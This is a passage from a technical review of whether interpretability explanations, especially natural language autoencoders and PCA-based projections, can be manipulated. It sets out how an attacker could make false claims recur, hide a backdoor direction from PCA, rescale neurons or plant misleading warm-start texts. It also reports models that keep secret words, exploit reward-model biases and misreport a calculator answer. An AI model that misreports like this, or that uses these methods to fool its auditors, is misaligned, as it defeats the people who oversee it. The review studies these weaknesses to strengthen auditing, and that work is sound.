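For NLAs, the simplest way to use several activations is to look for claims that recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last 10 tokens of each text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims in the final token's explanation. They counted how many of the earlier explanations contained each one. True claims recurred more often than false ones. The test covered only claims about the input text, which the judge could check, not claims about what the model was thinking.

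Looking for repeated claims helps because an NLA's false details often differ each time. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* gives the example of a text about a singer named Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was correct that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave three different names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Keeping only what was repeated would preserve the theme and discard the names.

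But even if repeated claims are more likely to be true than other claims, most of them may still be false. The same study tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that the source text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of their claims. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 claims are true, and that 60% of true claims recur but only 20% of false ones do (these recurrence rates are invented for illustration). Then 144 true claims and 152 false ones would recur, so 49% of the repeated claims would be true, compared with 24% of all claims.

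Manipulation can remove even this benefit. Repetition is informative only because false claims normally recur less often than true ones, and an attacker who knows about the repetition check will look for a change that makes a particular false claim recur. If true claims recur 60% of the time and she gets her false claims to recur as often, repetition no longer makes a claim more likely to be true. If her false claims recur more often than that, repetition makes a claim less likely to be true.

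Neighbouring explanations can also share errors without any manipulation, because they come from the same verbalizer and from activations that reflect almost the same text. If the errors in four readings are equally large and each pair has correlation *ρ*, the typical error of their mean is √((1 + 3*ρ*)/4) times that of one reading. Averaging therefore halves the error if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if their correlation is 0.8.

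Training does remove some shared errors. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment in which every explanation that an NLA first learned from ended with the same sentence about Carthage. At that stage, the sentence would have passed any repetition check, though it reflected nothing in the activations. Reinforcement learning removed it completely in fewer than 100 iterations, or 12% of the run. The paper attributes this to the 150-token limit on explanations, because the verbalizer does better by using the space for words that vary with the activation. This pressure acts against constant errors, but false claims that vary with the activation can help the reconstructor. The NLA that started from implausible statements kept producing them throughout training.

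A check that does not use the verbalizer is therefore more useful than another explanation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the test of any explanation should be independent of that explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an independent check in a case where a rigged calculator told Opus 4.6 that the answer to a sum was 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was relying on that. The researchers then used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, and found that the model did draw more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

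### Facts that appear in only one place

In the same calculator example, the NLA explanations also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the answer, not at the preceding tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A rule that kept only repeated claims would have hidden this evidence from readers.

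Averaging activations before explaining them causes a similar loss, though how much depends on how much of the text the model represents the fact across. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with "taboo" models, which other researchers had trained to keep a word secret. The explanations mentioned the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than elsewhere, so wider averaging steadily made it harder to recover. In another test, a model made up a fact after one of its tools failed. The signs of fabrication were about equally common throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until the window became longer than the passage. An inspector usually does not know in advance whether the fact she is looking for is concentrated in one place or spread out, so she would need to try several window sizes.

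Layers can also disagree without any manipulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had secretly learned to exploit known biases in reward models (the models that score responses during training). Explanations from an NLA that read a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned specific biases. A vote across layers could have rejected the correct finding. Disagreement between layers is a reason to investigate, but it is not by itself evidence of manipulation.

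Giving one NLA many layers as input avoids the need for voting. On six of the taboo models, the single-layer NLA recovered the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, its training layer. The 28-layer NLA was better at picking up such early information, and it was also more sensitive to concepts that the experimenters injected at layer 12. This sensitivity is useful if the injected concept affects what the model does. But an attacker who can edit activations could also exploit it, because she can influence the explanation through layers that a single-layer NLA would read only indirectly.

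Reading neighbouring tokens together has a different drawback, which is that the explanation copies more of the input. The 12-token NLA quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens directly from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary one. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, achieved an FVE of 0.64, while the 12-token NLA achieved about 0.8. Copying the input could therefore provide much of what an explanation needs for a good reconstruction. Copied text may be accurate and very stable, but it does not tell the inspector, who already has the input, what the model did with it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* found no sign so far that copying had harmed the NLA's performance on its auditing tests.

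Comparing how often a claim appears with how often it would appear by chance may work better than a majority vote. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested 12 taboo models, made by training four language models to hide each of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The NLAs had been trained on the original models. The explanations named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so a majority vote would have missed it every time. At positions where all the models had read identical text, the explanations named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, but another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text cannot account for that gap, so the explanations must reflect something in the activations.

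These rates allow a rough comparison of voting rules. Suppose an inspector reads 50 positions, and the secret word appears at 12% of them and a given wrong word at 2.8%. If positions were independent, the results would be as follows.

| Rule for accepting a word | Accepts the secret word | Accepts the wrong word |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 50 positions | 99.8% | 76% |
| At least 5 of 50 positions | 73% | 1.3% |
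| More than half | Almost never | Almost never |

The five-position rule works best here, but neighbouring explanations share errors, so a real inspector would get less reliable results. The inspector would also need a similar model without the secret to measure the chance rate, and an outside auditor may not have one. An attacker could beat the rule by reducing the word from 12% of positions to 2.8%. The word would then be as rare as a wrong word, and the rule would miss it almost 99% of the time.

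## Reducing activations to principal components before explaining them

An inspector can try to limit manipulation by keeping only a few directions of each activation and discarding the rest before the explainer receives it. The explainer then can't respond to anything in the discarded directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which activations vary most, regardless of how the network uses them, so it limits manipulation only to the extent that those directions also drive the network's behaviour.

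### How PCA works

Suppose an inspector has collected many activations from one layer. PCA then takes four steps:

1. Centre the activations by computing their mean, *m*, and subtracting it from each one.
2. Find the direction of length 1, *p*₁, for which the average of (*p*₁·(*a* − *m*))² is largest. This average is the variance along *p*₁. Then find *p*₂, which has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to *p*₁, and so on.
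3. Keep the first *k* directions.
4. Project each activation onto them, which means replacing *a* with

*a′* = *m* + (*p*₁·(*a* − *m*)) *p*₁ + … + (*pₖ*·(*a* − *m*)) *pₖ*

The four activations (6, 4, 5), (−2, −2, 5), (1.4, 1.8, 5) and (2.6, 0.2, 5) have mean (2, 1, 5). Subtracting it leaves (4, 3, 0), (−4, −3, 0), (−0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0). The variance is greatest along *p* = (0.8, 0.6, 0), where it is 12.5. It is only 0.5 along (−0.6, 0.8, 0), and the third neuron is constant. Keeping *p* alone therefore preserves 12.5/13, or 96%, of the variance. Projection leaves the first two activations unchanged, but the last two both become (2, 1, 5), so the explainer receives the same input for both.

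### Projection in the linear example

In the linear example, the output was *w·a* with *w* = (1, 0, 0), and an attacker could add any change of length *ε* that left the output fixed. Suppose the inspector now projects the activation onto *p* = (0.8, 0.6, 0) before explaining it, while the network still uses the full activation.

The attacker's best change is still (0, *ε*, 0). Its component along *p* is 0.6*ε*, so the explainer receives a change of 0.6*ε* × *p*, or (0.48*ε*, 0.36*ε*, 0). With *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reading moves by 0.576*ε*, compared with 0.8*ε* without projection. But projection makes it possible to manipulate an explainer with *u* = *w*, which just reports the output. Its reading now moves by 0.48*ε*, because the projection turns a change in the second neuron into an apparent change in the first.

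| Explainer | Rise in reading when the first neuron rises by 1 | Largest shift by an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), full activation | 0.6 | 0.8*ε* |
| *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), projected | 0.768 | 0.576*ε* |
| *u* = *w*, full activation | 1 | 0 |
| *u* = *w*, projected | 0.64 | 0.48*ε* |

After projection, the figure in the last column is 0.75*ε* times the figure beside it for both explainers. PCA improved the poor explainer but made the perfect one worse, because when only one direction is kept, every linear explainer computes the same quantity, *p·a*, multiplied by some constant. The angle between *p* and *w* therefore determines how exposed they all are to manipulation.

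Projection never helps the attacker if *w* lies inside the kept subspace. Projecting *u* then leaves *u·w* unchanged and cannot lengthen *u*, so the part of *u* perpendicular to *w* cannot grow. The same holds for a network with many outputs if every output's *w* lies inside the subspace. PCA does not guarantee this condition, because it chooses the subspace without using *w*.

Projection can also hide changes in behaviour. Adding (−3, 4, 0) to an activation lowers the output by 3, but the added vector is perpendicular to *p*, so the explanation stays the same. A robustness test would not detect this, because it covers only changes that preserve the output.

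### Directions that real data never takes

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* makes the best theoretical case for projection. It deals with heatmaps over inputs, but the reasoning also applies to activations. Real images lie on a thin surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. Training determines how a classifier behaves along that surface but barely constrains its behavior in directions leading off it. A gradient heatmap shows the slope in every direction, and most directions lead off the surface.

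The paper proves this as a theorem. Suppose the surface is *d*-dimensional and lies in a *D*-dimensional space, and the heatmaps are rescaled so that every entry lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Then for any classifier and any target heatmap, there is a second classifier that gives identical outputs on all real data and whose heatmap has a mean squared error of at most *d*/*D* from the target. The outputs on real data fix only *d* components of the gradient, so the owner can choose the others freely. For 784-pixel images on a 30-dimensional surface, the bound is about 0.04, while two unrelated random heatmaps would typically differ by about 0.17.

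For example, suppose a bank's lending model scores applicants using weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. The model discriminates heavily against women, and a gradient explanation shows this clearly. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in taxes, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision, but the gradient explanation then puts almost all the weight on income and taxes.

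The paper's remedy is to project the explanation onto the directions along the surface. If two classifiers agree everywhere on the surface, their slopes along it also agree, so their projected explanations are identical. For a linear explainer, this is equivalent to projecting the activation, since *u·*(*Pa*) = (*Pu*)*·a* for any projection *P*.

Projection works in the lending example only if the auditor knows the surface accurately. If she estimates the tax rate as 42% instead of 40%, her surface tilts by about one degree.

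| Explanation of the lending model | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest classifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Manipulated classifier | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1,000 |
| Either classifier, projected with the correct tax rate | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Manipulated classifier, projected with a rate of 42% | 0.9 | −16.9 | −7.1 |

Gender accounts for 88% of the explanation with the correct rate but under 4% with the wrong one. The bank's multiplier of 1,000 makes this example extreme. It also makes the fraud easy to catch in another way, because an applicant whose taxes differ slightly from the standard rate would get a very different score.

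The researchers took image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10, and retrained each one so that its heatmaps would show the number 42. The manipulated heatmaps had a structural similarity to the target of around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy fell by at most 0.24 percentage points on the first two datasets and 0.94 on CIFAR-10, and the average KL divergence from the original outputs stayed below 0.01. A single retrained network could produce misleading heatmaps under three gradient-based methods at once, so averaging those three methods would have given an auditor little protection.

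For the two simpler datasets, the researchers estimated the surface by fitting a 30-dimensional plane to each image's nearest neighbours in the training set, which is in effect PCA on a small neighbourhood. This failed on CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbours are often pictures of something else, so they trained an autoencoder for each class and used the directions in which its output could move. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

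After projection, the manipulated networks' heatmaps looked much like the originals. The researchers then retrained networks to manipulate the projected heatmaps, including one run that put more than twice as much weight on reaching the target. The projected heatmaps still changed much less than ordinary ones had. This is better evidence than most defences in this field have, because the attack was aimed at the defence. But the attacks ran on small images, and the researchers acknowledge that estimating the surface for a dataset like ImageNet is difficult and takes a lot of computation.

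PCA over a whole layer is a cruder version of the same idea. It fits one flat subspace to all the activations, and if the surface they lie on bends, that subspace needs more dimensions than the surface has. For instance, activations on a circle vary along a one-dimensional curve, but PCA needs two directions to hold them. An attacker can therefore move an activation off the circle while staying inside the subspace.

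### Keeping what matters to the output

The alternative to PCA in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* is called principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). It starts from relevance scores, such as those of layer-wise relevance propagation. Dividing each neuron's score by its activation gives a second vector, *c*, which describes how the output responds to each neuron. PRCA then chooses a matrix *U*, whose columns are *k* perpendicular directions of length 1, to maximise the average over a set of images of

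(*U*ᵀ*a*) · (*U*ᵀ*c*)

This is the relevance that passes through the kept subspace. A direction scores highly only if activations are large along it and the output responds to it. The solution is the *k* leading eigenvectors of the average of *ac*ᵀ + *ca*ᵀ, which are as quick to compute as ordinary principal components. If *c* equals *a*, PRCA reduces to uncentred PCA.

For a linear network, *c* is *w*, and the first PRCA direction lies halfway between *w* and the mean activation. With *w* = (1, 0, 0) and the mean of (2, 1, 5) from the earlier example, that direction is about (0.83, 0.11, 0.55). An attacker can then move the reading for *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) by 0.33*ε*, compared with 0.576*ε* under PCA. For *u* = *w*, however, the attacker can move it by 0.47*ε*, hardly better than PCA's 0.48*ε*. Maximising relevance brings the subspace closer to *w*, but the subspace still does not contain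 *w*. The third neuron's large average value pulls the PRCA direction towards that neuron, even though it has no effect on the output.

As a proof of concept, the researchers tried PRCA on manipulated heatmaps, using a late convolutional layer of VGG16 (Conv4_3) and one class, the Tibetan terrier. They computed the PRCA directions from activations at 20 places in each of 500 training images. They then used the attack by Dombrowski and colleagues to alter 50 validation images so that each image's relevance-propagation heatmap would resemble that of a random image from another class.

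The attack made the ordinary heatmaps closer to their targets than to the originals. When the researchers let relevance flow through only the first PRCA component, the heatmaps of the same altered images were closer to the originals than to the targets. Most of the manipulation was in the remaining relevance. Its positive part looked like the target. Its negative part looked like an inverted copy of the original and had cancelled out the dog in the full heatmap.

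Adding more components brought the manipulated heatmap back. This has to happen eventually, because all the components together make up the full activation, which produces the manipulated heatmap. The useful finding is that the first component was among the least affected. However, the experiment tested only one class at one layer of one network, and the attack targeted the ordinary heatmap rather than the first component itself.

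PRCA also chooses its directions using an explanation method that can be manipulated. Heo and colleagues retrained networks to mislead relevance propagation. If an auditor ran PRCA on one of these networks, she would compute *c* from false scores and might well keep the directions the network's owner wanted her to keep.

The same paper compared PRCA with PCA on unaltered images, which indicates how much of the network's reasoning a single direction can hold. The researchers removed patches of each image in the order given by the heatmap and measured how quickly the class score fell. A faster fall gives a lower result, which is better. For VGG16 with relevance propagation, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes, the result was 5.36 for PRCA, 7.92 for PCA and 5.97 for the full activation. In all six combinations of network and method, PRCA beat PCA, and PCA did worse than the full activation. On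 NFNet-F0, a newer network, PCA's direction did worse than a random one (6.64 against 5.46).

### How many components to keep

A smaller *k* excludes more changes but also discards more of what the network uses. *Fairwashing Explanations* uses 30 dimensions because they were enough to reconstruct the images well. A more common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, say 95%, but this can fail badly in language models.

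The reason is massive activations, which are enormous values in a few neurons at a few tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured their effect on the middle layers of ten language models and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The share was 97% in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so the 95% rule would keep only one direction in each, and that direction may be much the same whatever the text is about. An explainer that received only this direction would be very hard to manipulate, but it would have almost nothing to explain.

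Raising the threshold does not help much. If the first component holds 97% of the variance, explaining 99% of the total still leaves a third of the other 3% unexplained. Delisle and Tan found the same effect in sparse autoencoders they trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, which explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. An inspector should therefore set the threshold on the variance outside the first component. Leaving out the first token of each text is easier, but it works only in some models. It cut the first component's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

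Massive activations also make attacks look smaller than they are. If one component holds 99.9% of the variance, the standard deviation of everything else is only about 3% of the total. An edit of 1% of the total is then about a third as large as the ordinary variation in content.

The inspector needs a subspace that preserves the network's behaviour, and reconstruction of any kind is only a proxy for this. She can test for it directly by running the network on projected activations and raising *k* until its outputs stay within her tolerance. Delisle and Tan do something similar with sparse autoencoders: they measure how much worse a model predicts text when they replace an activation with its reconstruction. Her test will miss any behaviour that her inputs don't trigger.

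However many components an analyst keeps, testing with random noise will make the protection look better than it is. If she keeps 64 of 4,096 dimensions, the projection shortens a random edit by about seven-eighths. But an attacker who knows the subspace can put the whole edit inside it, and the projection will leave that edit unchanged.

PCA is likely to protect least against the attack that is easiest to carry out, which is changing a word in the prompt. The changed prompt produces another activation from real text, which tends to differ from the first along the directions that PCA keeps. Someone who edits activations directly may well use directions that no real text produces, and PCA removes most of those.

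### Behaviour that varies too little to keep

Suppose a model's owner has trained it to behave differently when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The phrase appears in one prompt in 10,000 and moves the activation by 10 along a direction that other prompts don't affect. Because the phrase is so rare, the variance along that direction is only about 10² × 0.0001, or 0.01. A direction along which ordinary activations vary by about 1 has a variance of about 1, so PCA ranks it far above the direction that reveals the hidden behaviour.

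The owner can also deliberately make a direction look unimportant. In a ReLU network, she can divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100. The network's outputs stay the same on every input, but the neuron's variance falls by a factor of 10,000, and PCA will probably discard it. Rescaling all the neurons to equal variance before running PCA undoes this change, but it also gives neurons that carry only noise as much influence as the rest. Relevance is harder to hide this way, because the neuron's activation shrinks by the same factor as the output's sensitivity to it grows.

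In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement about PCA in general. They consider it fast, stable and scalable, but point out that much of the interesting information in an activation depends on context, which overall variance can't capture. They add that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular, although the underlying features often overlap. They recommend it for small-scale settings and as a baseline.

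Part of that judgement rests on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well different methods find directions for 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Its PCA method took activations from texts that express a concept and used their first principal component as the concept's direction. A simpler method took the average activation of texts with the concept and subtracted the average of texts without it. The detection score is an AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and reflects how well adding the direction makes the model write about the concept while staying fluent and on task.

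| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders, but that dispute does not affect the gap between PCA and the difference of averages. PCA does worse because texts that express the same concept differ mostly in other respects, such as subject and style, so the direction of greatest variance among them need not represent the concept. Massive activations may also have made PCA's results worse, since the first component held 70% to 78% of the variance in the middle layers of the two Gemma-2 models that Delisle and Tan measured.

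These scores are only indirect evidence about projection, because Wu and colleagues tested whether a single component matches a named concept. An inspector who keeps 200 components only needs the concept to lie somewhere within their span, which is a much weaker requirement. The results do rule out treating the leading component as an explanation in itself. PCA does better on some other tasks. Barez and colleagues note that it can beat sparse autoencoders at locating where a model represents something, though it generally still trails simple methods that use labels.

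### Removing components to protect predictions

Several defences with similar names aim instead to stop an attacker from changing the network's answer. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) deals with systems that learn one kind of normal example and flag anything unlike it. Its method replaces the system's internal vectors with scaled copies of a principal vector learned beforehand, which confines an attacker's changes to a small subspace. The geometry is the same as when activations are projected before being explained, but here the projection is part of the system and changes what it computes.

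*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) does nearly the opposite. During fine-tuning of a language model, it removes the largest principal component of each sentence's token activations from the final layer and keeps everything else, because the dominant component may be noise. The paper reports that predictions on eight benchmark datasets became more robust while accuracy stayed comparable. Neither paper's robustness results measure whether an explanation could change while the prediction stayed the same, so they can't support a claim about explanations. A more stable prediction might even help an attacker, who has to keep the output fixed while searching for a misleading explanation.

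Putting the projection inside the network could still make explanations harder to manipulate. If the linear network itself used only the component along *p*, its output would depend on *p·a* alone. Any change that left the output fixed would also leave *p·a* fixed, so no explanation based only on the projected activation could change. If the network kept two or more directions and had a single output, the attacker would again have some freedom inside the subspace. A developer could build a network this way and accept any loss of accuracy, but an auditor who added the projection would be explaining a different network from the one in use.

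## Stress tests of explanations written in natural language

Most of the attacks described so far targeted older explainers. Researchers began testing natural language autoencoders (NLAs) only in 2026, and most of them altered the explainer or its text rather than the network being explained. Their results are weak evidence about how easily someone could manipulate an NLA through a prompt, but much better evidence about how much false text an NLA can produce while its own quality score stays high.

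### How an NLA works and learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related one at about the same time. According to Anthropic, training starts from three copies of one language model. The first is the target, whose weights stay frozen and whose activations the NLA will explain. The other two become the verbalizer and the reconstructor. An ordinary NLA covers a single layer of the target. In the main evaluations on Claude models, that layer was two-thirds of the way through the model.

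A language model normally converts each token of its prompt into a vector before the first layer. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to describe an activation. At one marked place in the prompt, the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces a token's vector. The verbalizer picks each token of its explanation at random according to its predicted probabilities, so a second run on the same activation can give a different explanation.

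The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one being explained. It processes a fixed prompt containing the explanation and computes an activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this activation is the state of a model that has just processed a description, not the activation being explained. A learned matrix multiplication plus a constant vector then converts the first activation into the second.

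An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start". They truncate snippets of text at random points, record the activation at the last remaining token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the truncated text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Claude receives only the text, so its summary is a guess at what the activation contains. After this stage, an NLA typically reaches a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

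Reinforcement learning does the rest. It minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the activation, scaled to length 1, and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. For the openly available models, the verbalizer writes several candidate explanations of each activation, and training makes the ones that reconstruct best more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same texts at the same time. FVE rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles, and the NLAs in the paper finished between 0.6 and 0.8.

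This procedure does not check an explanation against the text that the target model processed, or compare one explanation with another. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* emphasizes the second omission, noting that the procedure rewards a text for helping to rebuild one activation but gives no extra reward for ruling out a false account of the same activation.

### What an FVE of 0.7 leaves out

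The formula for the score is

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²)

where *m* is the mean activation. Suppose the average squared distance of the activations from their mean is 0.50. An FVE of 0.7 then leaves an average squared error of 30% of that, or 0.15. Taking square roots gives a typical distance of 0.71 and a typical error of 0.39, so the error is about 0.55 of the distance. A score of 0.7 sounds like a good copy, but the reconstruction is typically more than half as far from the real activation as the mean is. At an FVE of 0.8 the ratio is still 0.45.

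This gap gives an attacker two opportunities. The first is to hide something in the part of an activation that the NLA fails to reconstruct, since the same explanation can fit two activations equally well if they differ only in that part. FVE does not indicate which 30% of the variance is missing. The missing part might contain the behaviour an auditor is looking for, or nothing of interest, since variance is a poor guide to importance.

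The other opportunity is to change the text without changing the score much. If lengths are scaled so that the typical distance from the mean is 1, a typical error of √0.30, or about 0.55, gives an FVE of 0.70. Suppose a false claim shifts the reconstruction by 0.1. If the shift points directly away from the real activation, the error grows to 0.65 and the FVE falls to 0.58, which an inspector might notice. If the shift is at right angles to the existing error, the squared error rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, and the FVE falls to 0.69. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a shift unrelated to the existing error is almost always nearly at right angles to it, so most small falsehoods should lower the score very little.

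### Changing the texts an NLA starts from

In the summer of 2026, researchers on an AI safety training programme tested how much an NLA depends on the guesses Claude supplies for the warm start. They built the NLA described earlier that began from implausible statements. They worried that if the finished explanations depended entirely on Claude's guesses, an inspector could discard the NLA and ask Claude instead.

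They trained several NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B using Anthropic's released code, and changed only the texts Claude wrote. They do not state the layer, but it is probably layer 20, because they started from Anthropic's settings and Anthropic's released NLA for this model uses that layer, according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. To save money, they used 20,000 documents, a fifth of Anthropic's number. The control NLA, with normal guesses, reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

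In two of the experiments, the experimenters tried to plant an opinion. In the first, every guess ended with a call to destroy Carthage, which reinforcement learning soon removed. They chose this opinion because nobody holds it today. If the finished NLA had kept the sentence, that would have been evidence that Claude could make Qwen appear to have an ideology it lacks.

The second experiment made the opinion harder to remove. Claude had to work a love of Carthage into the substance of each guess, for example by comparing a list of shops to the city's merchant networks. The share of explanations that mentioned Carthage fell to 9% after 100 iterations of reinforcement learning and to 0.6% after 200. When training ended after 780 iterations, 2 of 1,000 explanations mentioned it, neither favourably (one referred to Carthage College). The experimenters suspect that the metaphors, like the fixed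 sentence, wasted space. They give no FVE for either Carthage run.

This is fairly reassuring about one kind of tampering. If someone made every explanation describe the model as honest, further training would tend to remove the claim. However, an attacker who controlled all of the training could stop it before that happened.

In the third experiment, which produced the worrying result, Claude had to identify each snippet's real features and then write related but entirely false nonsense instead of describing them. For an advertisement about arpilleras, a kind of Latin American textile picture, Claude claimed that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal. Across the snippets, though, Claude almost always quoted the last word correctly, which for this advertisement was "wheat".

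### Implausible and false

The experimenters call a claim plausible if it is objectively true of the text, and implausible otherwise. They avoid the words "true" and "false" because an explanation is supposed to describe an activation, and no one knows for certain what an activation contains. If a recipe for bread produced an activation about dogs, an explanation that mentioned dogs would be implausible but correct. The experimenters think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

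The plausibility test ran the NLAs on 1,000 texts outside the training data. Claude Opus 4.8 split each explanation into claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1. It was told to give partial credit generously and to skip any claim it could not judge.

At first, the reconstructor did much worse with false statements. After the warm start, it reached an FVE of 0.33 from Claude's false statements and 0.61 from the normal guesses. Both figures use texts written by Claude. In a later baseline run that used the verbalizer's text, the FVE at this stage was 0.35, in line with Anthropic's experience. Reinforcement learning then closed nearly all of the gap between false statements and normal guesses, and the two NLAs finished at 0.68 and 0.70.

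The NLA that started from false statements hardly caught up in plausibility. Its share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7%, while the normal NLA's fell from 21% to 7.6%. Someone who saw only the FVE could not have told which NLA to prefer, and even the better one was still wrong about the text in more than nine in ten of its claims.

One example text contained advice to follow a set on a leg machine with a manual exercise, and ended mid-word, at "exer". The normal NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people, while the other described a book about designing exercise programmes. Both got the general subject and the broken word right but invented most of the rest.

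The fall in the normal NLA's plausibility is a problem even without tampering. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reran Anthropic's recipe on three open models and also found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. On Claude models, however, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that early training improves an NLA's performance on all the auditing tests, but long training can then lower it on some of them. Training until the FVE stops rising may therefore produce a worse explainer than stopping sooner.

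### How false text can carry information

The experimenters offer two possible reasons why false explanations reconstruct so well. The first is that reconstruction depends mostly on the few parts that are true. An NLA explanation usually has three paragraphs, and the last one concerns the final token. They cite earlier work in which removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two made almost no difference. They also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 iterations.

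If this is the main reason, it should worry an auditor. The opening paragraphs tend to cover the genre and subject of the text, and remarks about an evaluation or a suspicious user are likely to appear there too. Someone could rewrite those paragraphs completely and lose only a few hundredths of FVE.

The second possible reason is that the false claims follow a pattern. If every bread recipe leads to a claim about dogs, the claim is wrong every time, but a reconstructor can learn that "dogs" indicates bread. The experimenters compare this to subliminal learning, in which a language model trained on numbers that another model generated also picks up that model's preference for a particular animal. Their data do not show which reason matters more, and both may contribute.

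In a quick follow-up prompted by a reader's question, one of the researchers replaced Claude's guesses with the last 64 tokens of the text. Given those exact tokens, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.81. The verbalizer was very bad at producing them, so the whole NLA reached only 0.19 after the warm start. Reinforcement learning raised that to 0.67, by which point the explanations were loose imitations of the text. For example, when the passage was about a web company that warned a television network about another web company, the NLA wrote about a consultant who helps a client find a new web developer, and ended on the same word as the original, "a".

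| What the NLA first learned from | Final FVE | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal guesses | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Claude's false statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Only the last paragraph of Claude's guesses | 0.67 | Not reported |
| The last 64 tokens of the text | 0.67 | Not reported |

Four very different kinds of text thus gave almost the same score. The experimenters conclude that their results, if they hold for larger models, cast doubt on the usefulness of NLAs. They do not measure transparency separately, for instance by testing what human readers learn from the text. But the second row of the table is nearly a clear case of text that isn't transparent. The reconstructor recovered 68% of the variance from that text, while a person who read it literally would learn the last word and a rough theme, but also pick up many errors.

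The evidence on faithfulness is less direct than the evidence on plausibility, because faithfulness depends on the network and not just the text. An activation at the last token may hold only the gist of a long passage. A verbalizer that has to write 150 tokens about it will then add details that the activation doesn't contain. These details are unfaithful to the activation, but partly because the activation itself lacks detail.

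### How far these results reach

The experimenters used one fairly small and dated model, little training data, and apparently one run for each condition. They acknowledge that Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 does much better. Its claims about themes were plausible 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Yet its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either main Qwen NLA. Larger models may well make NLAs more accurate, but evidently FVE can't be used to tell which NLAs are more accurate.

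All the runs explained a single activation, taken from the end of the text. There are no results for explaining several activations together or for reducing activations to their principal components. Neither remedy seems likely to help here, because both change the verbalizer's input but not how it has learned to describe that input.

The work tests manipulation by an unusual attacker, someone who supplies the explainer. A developer who released a model together with an NLA for it would be in that position, and an auditor could avoid the risk by training her own NLA. The false statements were indiscriminate, since the experimenters never tried to make an NLA give a particular false account.

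A targeted version would be more dangerous. Suppose the warm-start texts always swapped the words "candid" and "deceptive". They would carry exactly as much information as accurate texts, so training for reconstruction would create little pressure to undo the swap. The reconstructor starts out as a language model that already associates those words with their usual meanings, which would favour the accurate version. Nobody has run the experiment, so it is unknown whether this would be enough to reverse the swap.

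### Whether the reconstructor could expose a manipulated text

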